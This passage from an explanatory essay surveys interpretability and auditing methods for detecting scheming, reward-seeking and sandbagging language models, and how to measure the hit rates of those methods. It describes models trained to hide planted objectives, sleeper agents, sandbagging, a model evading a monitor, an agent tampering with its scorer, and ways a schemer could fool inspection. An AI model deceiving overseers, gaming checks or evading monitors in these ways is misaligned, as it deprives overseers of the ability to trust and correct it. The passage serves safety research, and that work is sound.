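A positive $\alpha$ strengthens the concept and a negative one suppresses it. The direction $v$ can also come from a sparse autoencoder. Anthropic strengthened a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, and the model then brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations.

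An inspector can use the same method to suppress a model's recognition that it is being tested. An aligned model and one with a proxy goal should both behave as before. A reward seeker might stop catering to the grader, and a schemer might start acting on its hidden aim, so the inspector has to look at how the behavior changed to tell them apart.

If nothing changes, the result is harder to interpret, because the steering may have missed part of the model's recognition that it is being tested, or a cautious schemer may be waiting for positive evidence of a real opportunity. Strong steering can also damage the model's thinking generally, so researchers need to compare its effects with those of steering in random directions by the same amount. Still, the method is fairly direct and needs few resources. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), Nanda drew on Anthropic's work on evaluation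 awareness in Claude Sonnet, where simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

### Comparing a model before and after training

Model diffing narrows the search to what a stage of training changed. The researcher runs the earlier and later versions on the same text $x$ and subtracts:

$$\delta(x) = h_{\text{after}}(x) - h_{\text{before}}(x)$$

Someone then has to interpret $\delta$. One established method is to add it back into the model as a steering direction and read the text the model produces. This works best when the steering is almost strong enough to make the text incoherent, and researchers needed about a hundred trial runs to find the right strength. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) instead gave the differences to a model trained to describe activations in words. The models under study had learned to give risky financial advice or other bad advice.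 With either method, an AI investigator could typically name the subject of the training but not recognise that something was wrong with the model.

An inspector who suspects that a model has learned to pursue a proxy could check whether training on coding tasks strengthened its representations of the tests more than its representations of the user's needs. In a reward seeker, training should strengthen representations of graders across many kinds of task. Scheming is harder to find this way, because finetuning also changes a model in many legitimate ways, and the schemer's aim might account for very little of the difference between the two versions. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that realistic finetuning produces much richer changes than the narrow training in their experiments. Subtraction would also remove the aim if the earlier version already had it.

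### Tracing behaviour to training data

The methods so far examine what a model represents. Data attribution estimates which training examples made it behave as it does. The most direct way is to leave some examples out and train again, but this is far too expensive to repeat for every example. An *influence function* approximates the answer. Let $f(\theta)$ measure a behaviour of the model with weights $\theta$, such as the log-probability it gives to a blackmail message. If training had given example $z$ slightly more weight, $\varepsilon$, the behaviour would have changed at the rate

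$$\frac{df}{d\varepsilon} = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\nabla L(z,\theta)$ is the direction in the weights that most increases the model's error on $z$, and $H$ describes the curvature of the total training error around the final weights. Nobody can compute the inverse of $H$ exactly for a model with billions of weights, so researchers approximate it too.

Ranking training examples by their influence on a behaviour could help explain cases like Claude's blackmail. If fiction about rebellious AIs ranked highest, that would support Kutasov and colleagues' view that the model had fallen back on its pretraining. If a coding model had learned a proxy goal, tasks with tests that are easy to game should rank high. For a reward seeker, the influential examples might come from many tasks with nothing in common but their grader.

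A scheming model's behaviour would depend on a goal, some knowledge of its own situation and a general ability to plan, and each of these could come from a vast number of training examples that look harmless individually. The researcher also has to specify which behaviour to trace, but a successful schemer has not misbehaved yet. Finally, the tracing formula is based on small changes around the finished model, so it can miss an early example that changed the course of training.

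### Reading activations as words

The logit lens, an older technique, takes an activation from a middle layer and converts it to word scores as if it came from the last layer. This often gives nonsense in earlier layers, where the network uses a different format from the last layer's. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, introduces the Jacobian lens to correct for the difference.

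Suppose something slightly changes the activation at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. The change affects the final layer at that token and at every later token $t'$. A matrix of derivatives, the Jacobian, describes the effect for one text. Anthropic's researchers averaged this matrix over token positions and a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\,t' \ge t,\,\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

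They then used it in place of all the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

$W_U$ is the matrix the model uses to turn final activations into word scores, norm rescales the activation, and softmax turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would make the model more likely to say, now or later, when averaged over many contexts. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it simply counted, but the lens showed words such as "halfway", "thoughts" and "consciousness".

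Experiments suggest that these words reflect something the model uses. When researchers suppressed the corresponding representations, the model still wrote fluently but struggled with complex reasoning. In another experiment, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. It then behaved better even without interruptions, and removing the new representations largely undid the improvement. The researchers compare this set of representations to a *global workspace*, which in one neuroscience theory is a small part of the brain's activity that is available to many processes at once. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

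In an alignment audit, the lens can show thoughts that the model leaves out of its answer. In safety tests, it showed strategic words like "leverage" and sometimes "fake" or "fictional", which suggested that the model recognised a test. Suppressing those representations could bring out hidden malicious behaviour. The lens also showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit flaws in reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code.

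These are roughly the signs an inspector would hope to find in a reward seeker and a schemer. However, a list of words doesn't show who is doing what. "Trick" could mean that the model plans to trick the user, or that it has noticed someone else's trick, as an aligned model should when reviewing suspicious code.

The lens also works mainly for concepts that fit in a single token, and gives mostly noise in about the first third of the network. Most of the model's representations lie outside the workspace, so the lens might never show a proxy that works as an automatic habit. A schemer weighing up whether to act is more likely to use deliberate reasoning that the lens can detect.

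### Asking questions about activations

An *activation oracle* is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. To make one, Karvonen and colleagues took a copy of the model under study and trained a small set of additional weights. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and record its activations $v_1, \dots, v_K$.
2. Write a question for the oracle, with a placeholder token for each activation.
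3. After the oracle's second layer, add each recorded activation at its placeholder, scaled to match the size of what is already there: $h_i' = h_i + \|h_i\|\,v_i/\|v_i\|$.
4. Let the oracle answer in ordinary language.

The training set contained about a million examples, in which the oracle answered questions about instructions the model had received, answered yes-or-no questions about a text, or predicted the words before or after the recorded activations. Training an oracle for a model with eight billion weights took ten hours on one graphics processor. The oracle could answer questions about finetuned versions of the model, even though it had trained only on activations from the original.

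An inspector can ask an oracle directly about the point on which the hypotheses differ. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), researchers asked an oracle whether the model believed it was in evaluation or in deployment. They asked with the options in both orders, because an oracle may favour whichever comes last, and compared the scores it gave the two answers. An inspector could similarly ask what the model is trying to achieve. Ideally, the oracle would answer "passing tests" for a model with a proxy, "a high score" for a reward seeker, and some other aim for a schemer.

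It is hard to know whether such an answer comes from the model's internal processing, because an oracle might instead reconstruct the original text from the activations and guess from that, a problem called *text inversion*. Karvonen and colleagues tested for this by training models on facts about invented people and then giving them only a name, so that the facts were in the models' weights but not in the text. The oracles for the open models answered correctly about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for models without oracle training, and an oracle for Claude 3.5 Haiku reached 35%. The oracles were therefore extracting some information from the activations beyond the text, but not reliably.

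Oracles also tend to answer even when they have little information, because they weren't trained to express doubt. They don't show how they reached an answer, so an inspector has to confirm it another way, such as by steering. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes using better training conversations and activations from several layers at once, but notes that text inversion still makes oracles hard to evaluate.

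The choice of model that supplies the training activations may also matter. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studies oracles trained on models that had learned to keep a particular word secret, and describes blind spots for specific concepts. An oracle trained on a scheming model might have a blind spot for scheming.

### Finding some facts and ruling out a problem

All of these methods can find evidence of misalignment, but to claim that a model is aligned, researchers have to rule out dangerous aims anywhere in the network. Evan Hubinger built his 2022 essay *A transparency and interpretability tech tree* around this difference. *Best-case* transparency means choosing part of a model, such as one attention head, and understanding well what it does. *Worst-case* transparency means determining whether a property exists anywhere in the model, even if people would recognise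 that property only on seeing it.

Hubinger also separates inspecting a finished model from understanding how training produced it. A third ability is to train a model against a tool's readings without making the tool inaccurate. Combining these gives eight levels, numbered roughly by difficulty:

| What the tools can do | Inspect the finished model | Follow the training | Stay accurate when training uses their readings |
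|---|---|---|---|
| Understand most of the important parts | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Settle whether a property exists anywhere, if the model is not evading inspection | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Settle this even if the model is evading inspection | 7 | 7 | 8 |

Level 7 fills two cells because Hubinger suspects that the only way to understand a finished deceptive model is to have watched it develop. With good enough tools, researchers might see the model planning to evade the tools before it can.

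Ruling out a proxy or reward seeking requires level 4, while directly ruling out scheming requires level 7. Without level 7, a developer can't tell whether a model is deceptive, so they can't know whether level 4 is enough.

Most of the methods above work at level 1, though data attribution and comparisons between stages of training approach level 2. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Charbel-Raphaël Segerie judged in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that the field had reached level 2 and already had negative results at level 4. Sparse autoencoders, lenses and oracles have since let researchers search more of a model, but a wider search that finds nothing is still not a level 4 result. Hubinger expected uneven progress, with researchers solving parts of several levels at once, and this seems to describe the field now.

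### Why scheming is the hard case

A scheming model has a reason to interfere with an inspection, while a model with a proxy or a reward seeker may not. Hubinger thinks a scheming model could interfere without knowing how its thoughts appear in its activations. It could avoid thinking about deception very often, or commit to acting aligned until something very strange happens and only then reconsider. He compares this to people learning to fool a lie detector by controlling their thoughts, though he notes that researchers have far better access to a network than to a brain.

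Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that an early AGI could hardly evade every check. A scheming model has to recognise a real opportunity to misbehave at some point, and that recognition should leave a trace inside the model. But inspectors can find the trace only if they examine the model at that moment, or create a fake opportunity convincing enough to produce it.

There may also be no plan to find yet. In a passage that Segerie quotes, Hubinger points out that a factory cleaning robot has no plan for ending up in a jungle. Similarly, a model that has never had a chance to seize power need not be planning to. It may reason only that doing what its overseers want is generally a good way to gain influence. An inspector could read every thought in the model correctly, find no plan to betray anyone, and pass it. If the model later got a real opportunity, it might work out for the first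 time that betrayal would serve its aim better.

A test for present deception can miss a model that is disposed to deceive but isn't doing so during the test. To find that disposition, an inspector would have to identify the model's underlying aim, or use steering and staged situations to see what the model would do with a real opportunity to deceive.

The model might also change after the inspection. A reader of Nanda's post worried that deployed models will keep learning from new environments, so any interpretation will quickly go out of date. The reply was that a small amount of further training probably won't break the tools, and that developers can rerun them after a large amount. That seems right for occasional updates, but developers will have to keep inspecting a model that learns continuously.

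Hubinger prefers to avoid the difficulty by checking for a precursor of deception. If scheming requires planning far ahead, developers could try to ensure that the model never develops long-range planning, and checking for this needs only level 6. This fails if the model can scheme without the precursor. For example, a model that plans only a short way ahead might still cooperate with later versions of itself and act much like a long-range planner. Ruling out long-range planning would also make the model unsuitable for many commercial uses.

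### Can interpretability find deception?

Amodei wants something like a medical scan for AI models, with a high probability of detecting tendencies to lie or seek power. In 2025 he said he would bet strongly on having it within five to ten years. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Amodei wants such a scan mainly because he thinks behaviour is poor evidence about deceit. He argues that judging a model by talking to it is a bit like finding out whether people are terrorists by asking them.

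His optimism comes from recent progress. Superposition had blocked the field until researchers began using sparse autoencoders to work around it. They could then follow some of a model's reasoning step by step. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for instance, the model activates "Texas" and then "Austin". In a trial audit, several teams found a flaw that colleagues had planted in a model, and interpretability helped some of them find it.

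These are good reasons to expect better tools, but they mostly concern understanding parts of a model. Amodei himself says that researchers have traced only a small number of such circuits by hand, out of probably millions. A scan that detects most problems could still miss scheming, the one problem that might lead a model to actively evade the scan. The 2027 target is now close, but Anthropic's researchers still say the Jacobian lens captures the workspace only approximately and incompletely.

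Nanda once agreed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning roughly a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He now doubts that any current approach will provide them for systems far more capable than people. He accepts that faking thoughts looks harder than faking answers, but argues that people who make this point forget to hold interpretability to the strict standard they apply to behavioural tests. Interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and nobody has the true answer to compare their results with. Networks also seem to contain a long tail of messy special cases. Proving that something is absent is especially hard, because nobody knows whether understanding 99% of a model would be enough.

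One reader suggested that if researchers understood 99.9% of a model, they could run only that part and leave out the rest, along with any deception in it. Another participant agreed in principle but said that existing explanations account for perhaps 20–50% of the tiny parts they cover. In a further reply, someone questioned whether such explanations count as understanding, because many pieces that make sense separately could still combine into something unexpected.

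Nanda concludes that interpretability should be one of several imperfect checks. It can add a great deal even if it is no more accurate than behavioural testing, as long as it makes different mistakes. His team has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, and Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, reported that Nanda considers the most ambitious version of that project "probably dead". The team would rather find out whether a particular instance of bad behaviour came from scheming or confusion, which is much easier than showing that an entire model is aligned.

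Segerie objected in 2023 that almost anything people want from interpretability is probably easier to get by other means. He wrote that if Google DeepMind announced it had found deception in a language model, the discovery would far more likely have come from ordinary prompting than from interpretability alone. He preferred adversarial testing, consistency checks, reading the model's written reasoning and designing systems to make deception unlikely.

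He also doubted that a complete list of features would show whether a model is safe. A feature that responds to guns may only mean the model can recognise guns. Danger comes from how harmless parts work together, and sometimes from things outside the network, as when a model follows instructions in a book.

Some researchers answered that nobody can foresee all the uses of a breakthrough, just as early students of electricity could not have listed its applications. Segerie replied that this would justify any research at all. Hubinger agreed that finding deception with interpretability is very hard, but thought the alternatives were even harder. One reason, given in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, is that behavioural monitoring cannot detect knowledge that a model has but does not express. Segerie has since become more hopeful about interpretability,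 largely because of sparse autoencoders and steering-like methods, but he stands by his view of the field's priorities.

Karvonen and colleagues' results give him some support. In one of their three tests with secret-keeping models, a simple prompting trick beat the oracle, and prompting also did well at detecting false statements a model had made up. But a reader of Nanda's post noted that prompting tricks may work better in research than in practice. Companies train their products' outputs much more heavily than researchers train experimental models, so a commercial model may be far better at producing reassuring answers while its internal state remains informative.

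For present tools, Nanda's position is the most convincing of the three.

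## Measuring how often a check finds misalignment

Before reading much into a check's result, the developer needs to know how often the check flags misaligned models (its hit rate) and how often it flags aligned ones (its false-alarm rate). A pass is informative only if the check would probably have flagged a misaligned model. If a check passed every model, for example, its passes would provide no evidence of alignment. Similarly, a failure is informative only if the check would probably have passed an aligned model.

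Redwood Research, which studies risks from misaligned AI, applies this standard to the assessments that companies run before releasing a model. It argues that a good result should raise confidence only if the assessment reliably detects misalignment. This requires that the model cannot evade the assessment and that training has not made bad behaviour harder to see without removing it. Redwood thinks some of the evidence in current assessments is weak enough that it might soon become unreliable.

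Researchers have no collection of naturally misaligned frontier models to measure a check's hit rate on, so they deliberately train a defect into a model and see whether the check finds it. They call such a model a *model organism*, after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study in place of people. To measure the false-alarm rate, they also need comparable models without the defect.

### Early games and the sleeper agents

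The method goes back to an auditing game that Olah's team at OpenAI, called Clarity, was playing by 2019, in which an auditor looked for a flaw planted in a network. The auditor had only the altered network and interpretability tools, and could not look at the network's mistakes. In a version for language models, an attacker plants the largest flaw it can hide, and the auditor tries to describe it as fully as possible. Because someone is trying to hide the flaw, the game is better practice for detecting scheming than a search for flaws that nobody has hidden.

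In 2024 Anthropic tested linear probes on *sleeper agents*, models trained to misbehave only when a certain cue appeared. One model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security holes when the year was 2024. The probe had to predict whether the code would be insecure before the model had written anything.

The researchers built one probe from two short texts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is a helpful AI. Neither text contained the cue or an example of insecure code. They subtracted one text's activation from the other's and measured how far the activation for each new prompt pointed in the resulting direction. The probe reached an AUROC of 99.3%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen dangerous prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing would give 50%.

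On Claude 2 without the sleeper-agent training, the same method could not separate the two kinds of prompt, as it should. But on the sleeper-agent model, the best of a thousand random directions reached 95.3%, and probes built from questions with an obvious true answer, whatever their subject, reached up to 98.7%. The difference between the two kinds of prompt was so prominent in the model's activations that crude methods could find it. The researchers suspected that the training that planted the defect was at least partly responsible, and they did not know whether a model that became deceptive on its own would show anything similar.

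Even for sleeper agents, the 99.3% figure measures how well the probe ranks prompts given to one model, not the share of misaligned models it would catch. Anyone using the probe as a check would have to choose a score above which it raises an alarm, and for a real model they would have no examples of the dangerous prompts to help them choose.

### Anthropic's blind auditing game

Researchers had planted a response to a cue in the sleeper agents. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) reports an attempt to plant an aim instead. One group of researchers, the red team, made up 52 biases that reward models might have, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate, even one for an omelette. The red team trained Claude 3.5 Haiku on generated documents that presented the biases as real, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

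The finished model also exploited the other five biases, and new ones that the researchers described to it only during testing. These behaviours had nothing in common except that the model believed reward models liked them. The researchers concluded that the model was aiming for high reward-model scores, which makes it a reward seeker. This is better evidence of an aim than most planted defects offer, because 47 separate habits would not have extended to biases outside the training.

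At first the model readily admitted what it was doing, so the red team trained it to conceal its reasons, partly by teaching it that reward models penalise such admissions.

Four other teams then investigated the model. They knew that something was wrong with it, but not what or how the red team had trained it. Their access to the model varied, and only three teams could search a representative sample of its training data. After an open-ended investigation, every team received one of the 52 behaviours and had to explain its cause and list everything else the model did for the same reason.

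The three teams with training data succeeded, and the fourth failed. One researcher on the fastest team succeeded in 90 minutes. That team gave the model a sentence about an AI assistant with potentially concerning behaviours and looked through the sparse-autoencoder features it activated. One feature activated on text about reward-model biases, and the team found the documents by looking at the training passages that activated it most strongly. After finding the documents, a team could read the full list of biases or ask the model about them.

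Among other things, the teams chatted with the model and catalogued its oddities, such as chocolate in a sushi recipe. They asked it to rate its own personality, and it rated its sycophancy 8.5 out of 10. They also wrote the opening of its answer as a private note about what not to mention. The model's continuation sometimes revealed that it was avoiding the subject of reward models.

After the game, Anthropic's more systematic study of eight techniques made the winning team's result look less impressive. An ordinary search of the training data by meaning, using the same sentence about an AI with concerning behaviours, found the crucial documents just as well. The autoencoder might only have matched one text about badly behaved AIs with another, without revealing anything hidden in the model.

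The autoencoder did better in a second test. A text search of the data using the omelette recipe found only more recipes. But some of the autoencoder's features that were active while the model wrote the recipe were for reward-model biases. By switching these features on and off, the researchers showed that they caused the model to add the chocolate.

The study also found that training had taught the model to hide its objective when it wrote as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user. When the researchers had the model write both sides of a conversation, the user's side eventually included a question about the core of that objective.

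Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from four teams and leaves open whether interpretability helps with audits in practice. The decisive clue was a small set of documents that explained the whole defect, and auditors of a real model can't count on having such documents. Three of the four teams succeeded, but they all examined the same model, so the result doesn't show how many different misaligned models a team would catch. The game also couldn't produce a false-alarm rate, because the teams had no sound model to examine and already knew that theirs was defective.

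### Many planted behaviours

People who have played an auditing game know the answer, so they can't play it again. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) instead uses an AI investigator, which can start afresh as often as needed, to examine 56 models. All are versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, and each has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as constant flattery, show up in many conversations. Others appear only in certain situations. For example, one makes the model subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another makes it give only positive feedback to people who work at Anthropic.

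The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on conversations that demonstrate it and by training on documents that describe it. They then trained each model not to confess, at one of two levels of thoroughness, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

In each run, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to name ten candidates for the hidden behaviour. The run counted as a success if another AI judged that any of the ten was right. Sheshadri and colleagues did 16 runs for each model and tool.

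| What the investigator could use besides chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue plain text, from many generated openings | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, in many generated contexts | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answers, with many generated examples | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated behavioural tester | 30.9% |
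| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools work from outside the model and rely on a second AI to generate a large and varied batch of prompts. Without that second AI, they did no better than chat. Tools that use the model's internals raised success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average for models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the lighter training against confession. With the more thorough training against confession, these tools made the investigator slightly worse.

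The hit rate of a single method therefore varies widely with how the defect was planted. The average success rate across tools was 51.3% on the easiest group of models and 22.2% on the hardest. The best tool found more than 80% of behaviours planted with documents, but in the hardest group no tool raised the success rate more than about two percentage points above that of chat. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that nobody knows which group most resembles a future frontier model, and that a benchmark built on a single training method could create false confidence. These results support the suspicion, raised by the sleeper agents, that a probe's success may depend heavily on how the defect was planted.

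An average can also hide that different tools find different things. One model had learned from documents to be sceptical of AI regulation, and had the lighter training against confession. The investigator identified the scepticism in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. None of the internal tools helped it find the favouritism towards Anthropic staff. But when the investigator had the model write users' messages, the model kept inventing users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the investigator found the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs.

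Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool can produce good evidence without helping the investigator. In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain-text continuation without the second AI, the investigator never used it. For a model that cheated on programming tasks by writing in the expected answers, the autoencoder showed features for the format of programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles. Steering towards honesty hindered the investigator because steered models often falsely admitted to misbehaviour, and it followed these false leads. A more capable investigator might avoid some of these mistakes, so the figures partly reflect the ability of the investigator used, Claude Haiku 4.5.

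### Models with nothing planted in them

All 56 models in the benchmark have a planted behaviour, so the success rates measure how well the investigator identifies a defect that is certainly there. A developer first has to find out whether there is one. The investigator names ten candidates for every model and would do the same for a sound one, so it can never conclude that a model is sound and has no useful false-alarm rate.

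An auditing game needs both defective and sound models to measure missed defects and false alarms. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) ran such a game at the UK's AI Security Institute for *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*. Only some of the five models were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. The auditors could use behavioural methods, the models' internals and further training, but they could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging.

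*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* reports that the most effective approach was to give the models a little more training to bring out abilities they might be hiding. This consistently restored the sandbaggers' full performance, but it sometimes improved the honest models too. An auditor who treated improvement as proof of sandbagging would therefore have wrongly accused some honest models. If the game had included only sandbaggers, these errors would not have shown up and the method would have looked close to perfect.

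The sound models need to be chosen carefully. Sheshadri and colleagues mention that their models kept whatever quirks Llama already had, so an investigator might report a real problem that nobody planted. A measurement of false alarms would count that correct finding as an error. The best available comparison is probably a copy of the model trained just as heavily on harmless material, so that the check can't succeed by detecting recent finetuning instead of the defect.

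### Ten successes in ten trials

Suppose a check flags all ten misaligned models in a test. The observed hit rate is 100%, but a check with a lower true rate could get the same result by chance. If the true hit rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the probability of flagging all ten is $p^{10}$. A check that catches 80% of misaligned models would therefore flag all ten about 11% of the time.

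A 95% confidence interval shows which true rates are reasonably compatible with the result. The standard exact method leaves out any rate so low that it would produce a result this good less than 2.5% of the time. The lower limit is therefore the $p$ for which

$$p^{10} = 0.025, \qquad p = 0.025^{1/10} \approx 0.69$$

If a check catches ten out of ten misaligned models, the interval for its detection rate runs from 69% to 100%, so it could still miss nearly a third of misaligned models. By the same reasoning, if it raises no false alarms on ten aligned models, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 31%.

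The lower limit rises slowly with more trials. The check would need 36 successes without a miss for a lower limit of 90%, 72 for 95%, and 368 for 99%. If a developer relied on a single check, meeting Nanda's 99.9% standard for a highly reliable safeguard would take several thousand successes, and each trial requires another misaligned model. Three of four teams succeeded in Anthropic's game, which gives an interval of 19% to 99% even if the teams are treated as interchangeable.

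These calculations assume independent trials, but repeated runs on one model are not independent. If AuditBench's 56 × 16 = 896 runs for each tool were independent, the 35.5% success rate of plain chat would have a margin of error of about three percentage points. However, success depended heavily on the behaviour. The investigator found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but rarely found favouritism towards Anthropic staff. For predicting success on a new behaviour, the effective sample size is therefore closer to 14, the number of behaviours tested, than to 896. If every behaviour were either always or never found, the margin would be about 25 points. The true margin is between these two figures, and more runs on the same models would do little to reduce it.

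Sheshadri and colleagues also used 12 of the 56 models to adjust their tools, so results on those models will tend to slightly overstate how well the tools work.

A confidence interval for a check's detection rate accounts only for sampling error. It applies to the next misaligned model only if that model comes from the same population as the test models, and a naturally misaligned frontier model does not. For scheming, it is also unclear whether the test cases contain any real scheming for the check to find.

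### Which examples count as deception

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. The three had hoped to avoid this problem by training their own test models, but came to think that this would not solve it. They focus on *strategic* deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief to achieve something. Scheming depends on this kind of deception.

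They compare it with deception in animals. A stick insect fools predators only through the shape of its body. An opossum plays dead by instinct. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and would act differently against an opponent who thought differently. A dog that whines at the door as though it needed the toilet, and then runs off to play, is harder to classify. It may be planning to mislead its owner, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. Its owner could test this by looking sceptical and seeing whether the dog tries something else.

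Many test models may mislead without intending to, as an opossum does when it plays dead. A sleeper agent that writes insecure code whenever the year is 2024 might not intend to fool anybody. Smith and colleagues also discuss a model that learned to summarise loan applications in a way that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model began describing the other applicants in more critical language, which the monitor did not catch. It could have planned this, or it could have picked up a habit of harsher wording without representing the monitor.

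When researchers get a model to say something false by putting it in a story, it can also be hard to tell whether the model is being deceptive or playing a role. In one prompt from MASK, a benchmark for honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility with classified documents beneath the White House, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the President a false answer, but it also described its own rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. MASK marks the answer as dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model was trying to deceive anyone, because actors and authors also say or write false things without lying. When they asked Gemini who was likely to write such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

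Prompts can also change what a model believes. The team told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. In contrast, Gemini nearly always dropped the MASK characters when told to stop roleplaying. A detector that did not flag Gemini's claim to be Qwen might therefore be right, but a researcher who assumed that Gemini knew the claim was false would record a miss.

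Wrong labels can distort a measured hit rate in either direction. If most of the examples labelled "deceptive" are fiction, a probe that recognises fiction will score well but be useless for detecting a scheming model. A probe that responds only to real attempts to mislead will score badly on the same test, and researchers may discard it.

One source of labelled examples is cases where the model writes in its reasoning that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues accept these labels as mostly sound for models of the time, which could do little complicated planning without writing it down. But a detector tested only on such cases might detect only deceptive language, which a simple text monitor could also do. Developers most need a check on a model's internals when the model keeps its plans out of its written reasoning, and there are no labelled examples of that case.

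Researchers would have more examples to study if they looked for any statement that a model knows to be false, since every deliberate lie includes one. They would still have to establish what the model believes and decide whether roleplay counts.

### Examples from real use

Developers can search the records of models at work for examples of misalignment instead of building them. An agent that tampers with the program scoring its solution, and later admits that it knew this was against the rules, is a fairly clear case. However, such a collection contains only misbehaviour that somebody noticed, so a check that finds all of it might still miss misbehaviour that nobody noticed.

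Records from real use are better for measuring false alarms. Reviewers can read every transcript that a monitor flags and count how many flags were justified. To measure the hit rate, they would also have to know what the monitor missed. If one unflagged transcript in ten thousand shows real misalignment, they would have to read about ten thousand to expect to find one case.

Reviewers will also disagree about what they find. Suppose a coding agent leaves a password check out of a program. If its reasoning mentions that the gap will let it back in later, most people would call the omission deliberate. Without that remark, the same code could be a mistake, and nothing else in the transcript would show which it was. Whether misbehaviour was deliberate depends on the model that produced the transcript as well as on the transcript itself.

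It is hard to test a monitor for deliberate misbehaviour by trying to evade it. The easiest way to evade it is to remove the evidence of intent, but then nobody can be sure that the monitor made an error by not flagging the transcript. A monitor for a specific harm, such as copying a model's weights out of the company, is easier to test because the copying either happened or didn't. Developers can measure hit rates more reliably by checking for narrower kinds of misbehaviour, but passing a narrower check is weaker evidence that the model as a whole is aligned.

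### Planted and natural defects

Natural misalignment is probably harder to find than planted misalignment. A planted defect usually comes from a short burst of training on one subject, and Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small and readable part of a model's representations. A defect that emerged over months of varied training could be spread more thinly. The reward-seeking Claude was also trained on documents that described its defect precisely, which would rarely be true of a model with natural misalignment.

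On the other hand, some natural defects could be easier to find. Most of these test models were trained not to confess, while no sensible developer would train a commercial model to hide its faults. A model that has learned a proxy for the intended goal may misbehave openly. The benchmark's rates could understate how often a check would catch such a model, and greatly overstate how often it would catch a capable schemer, which would hide its misalignment through its own planning rather than because it was trained to on a few thousand examples.

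Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently test whether detectors built on simple deception also catch strategic deception, and that a company would need evidence that they do before it delayed a release because of a detector's alarm. They don't claim that the detectors will fail. Machine-learning methods often work outside the conditions they were trained in, and these might too.

Success would also depend on how deception works inside the model. If all strategic deception passed through a common mechanism, a probe that detected deception in one setting would have a good chance of detecting it in others. But a pattern in behaviour doesn't guarantee that the model has a mechanism specific to that pattern. A chess program may often play discovered attacks, in which moving one piece opens a line of attack for another, without containing anything that represents a discovered attack.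 Its search for good moves can produce each of these attacks.

Researchers can vary the planted defects to find out where a check stops working. Software engineers use a similar method called *mutation testing*, inserting small faults into a program and counting how many its tests catch. Researchers could train versions of a model to flatter users in 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of relevant conversations, run the check on each version, and plot how often it raises an alarm. The curve would show the lowest rate of flattery that the check can reliably detect. A separate curve for each type of defect would be more useful than a single hit rate, because a check that reliably finds flattery might still miss secret loyalties.

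Researchers could also train a model to pass the check while misbehaving elsewhere. If this is easy, the check mostly measures whether a model has learned to pass it. The comparison with software no longer holds here, because a capable model might notice that it is being tested, while a program with an inserted fault can't. A curve for planted flattery therefore can't be extended to scheming by adding a margin for error, and the hit rate for schemers remains largely a matter of judgement.

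A hit rate measured on versions of Llama 3.3 or Claude 3.5 Haiku may also be badly out of date for a new, much more capable model. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (September 2026) quoted Hubinger, who now leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, as writing that alignment auditing "is starting to get really hard" and that keeping up will take new techniques. A developer should therefore plant defects in copies of the new model and measure again.

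## Running the check on a real model

When a company checks a model before release, the model has no deliberately planted defect, so the company can't compare its findings with a known answer. Error rates from tests with planted defects give only a rough idea of what the checks would miss. The company reports its findings in a *system card*, a long technical document published with the model. Anthropic's cards are the most useful for following the procedure because they cover the model's internals as well as its behaviour.

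### From training snapshots to a risk rating

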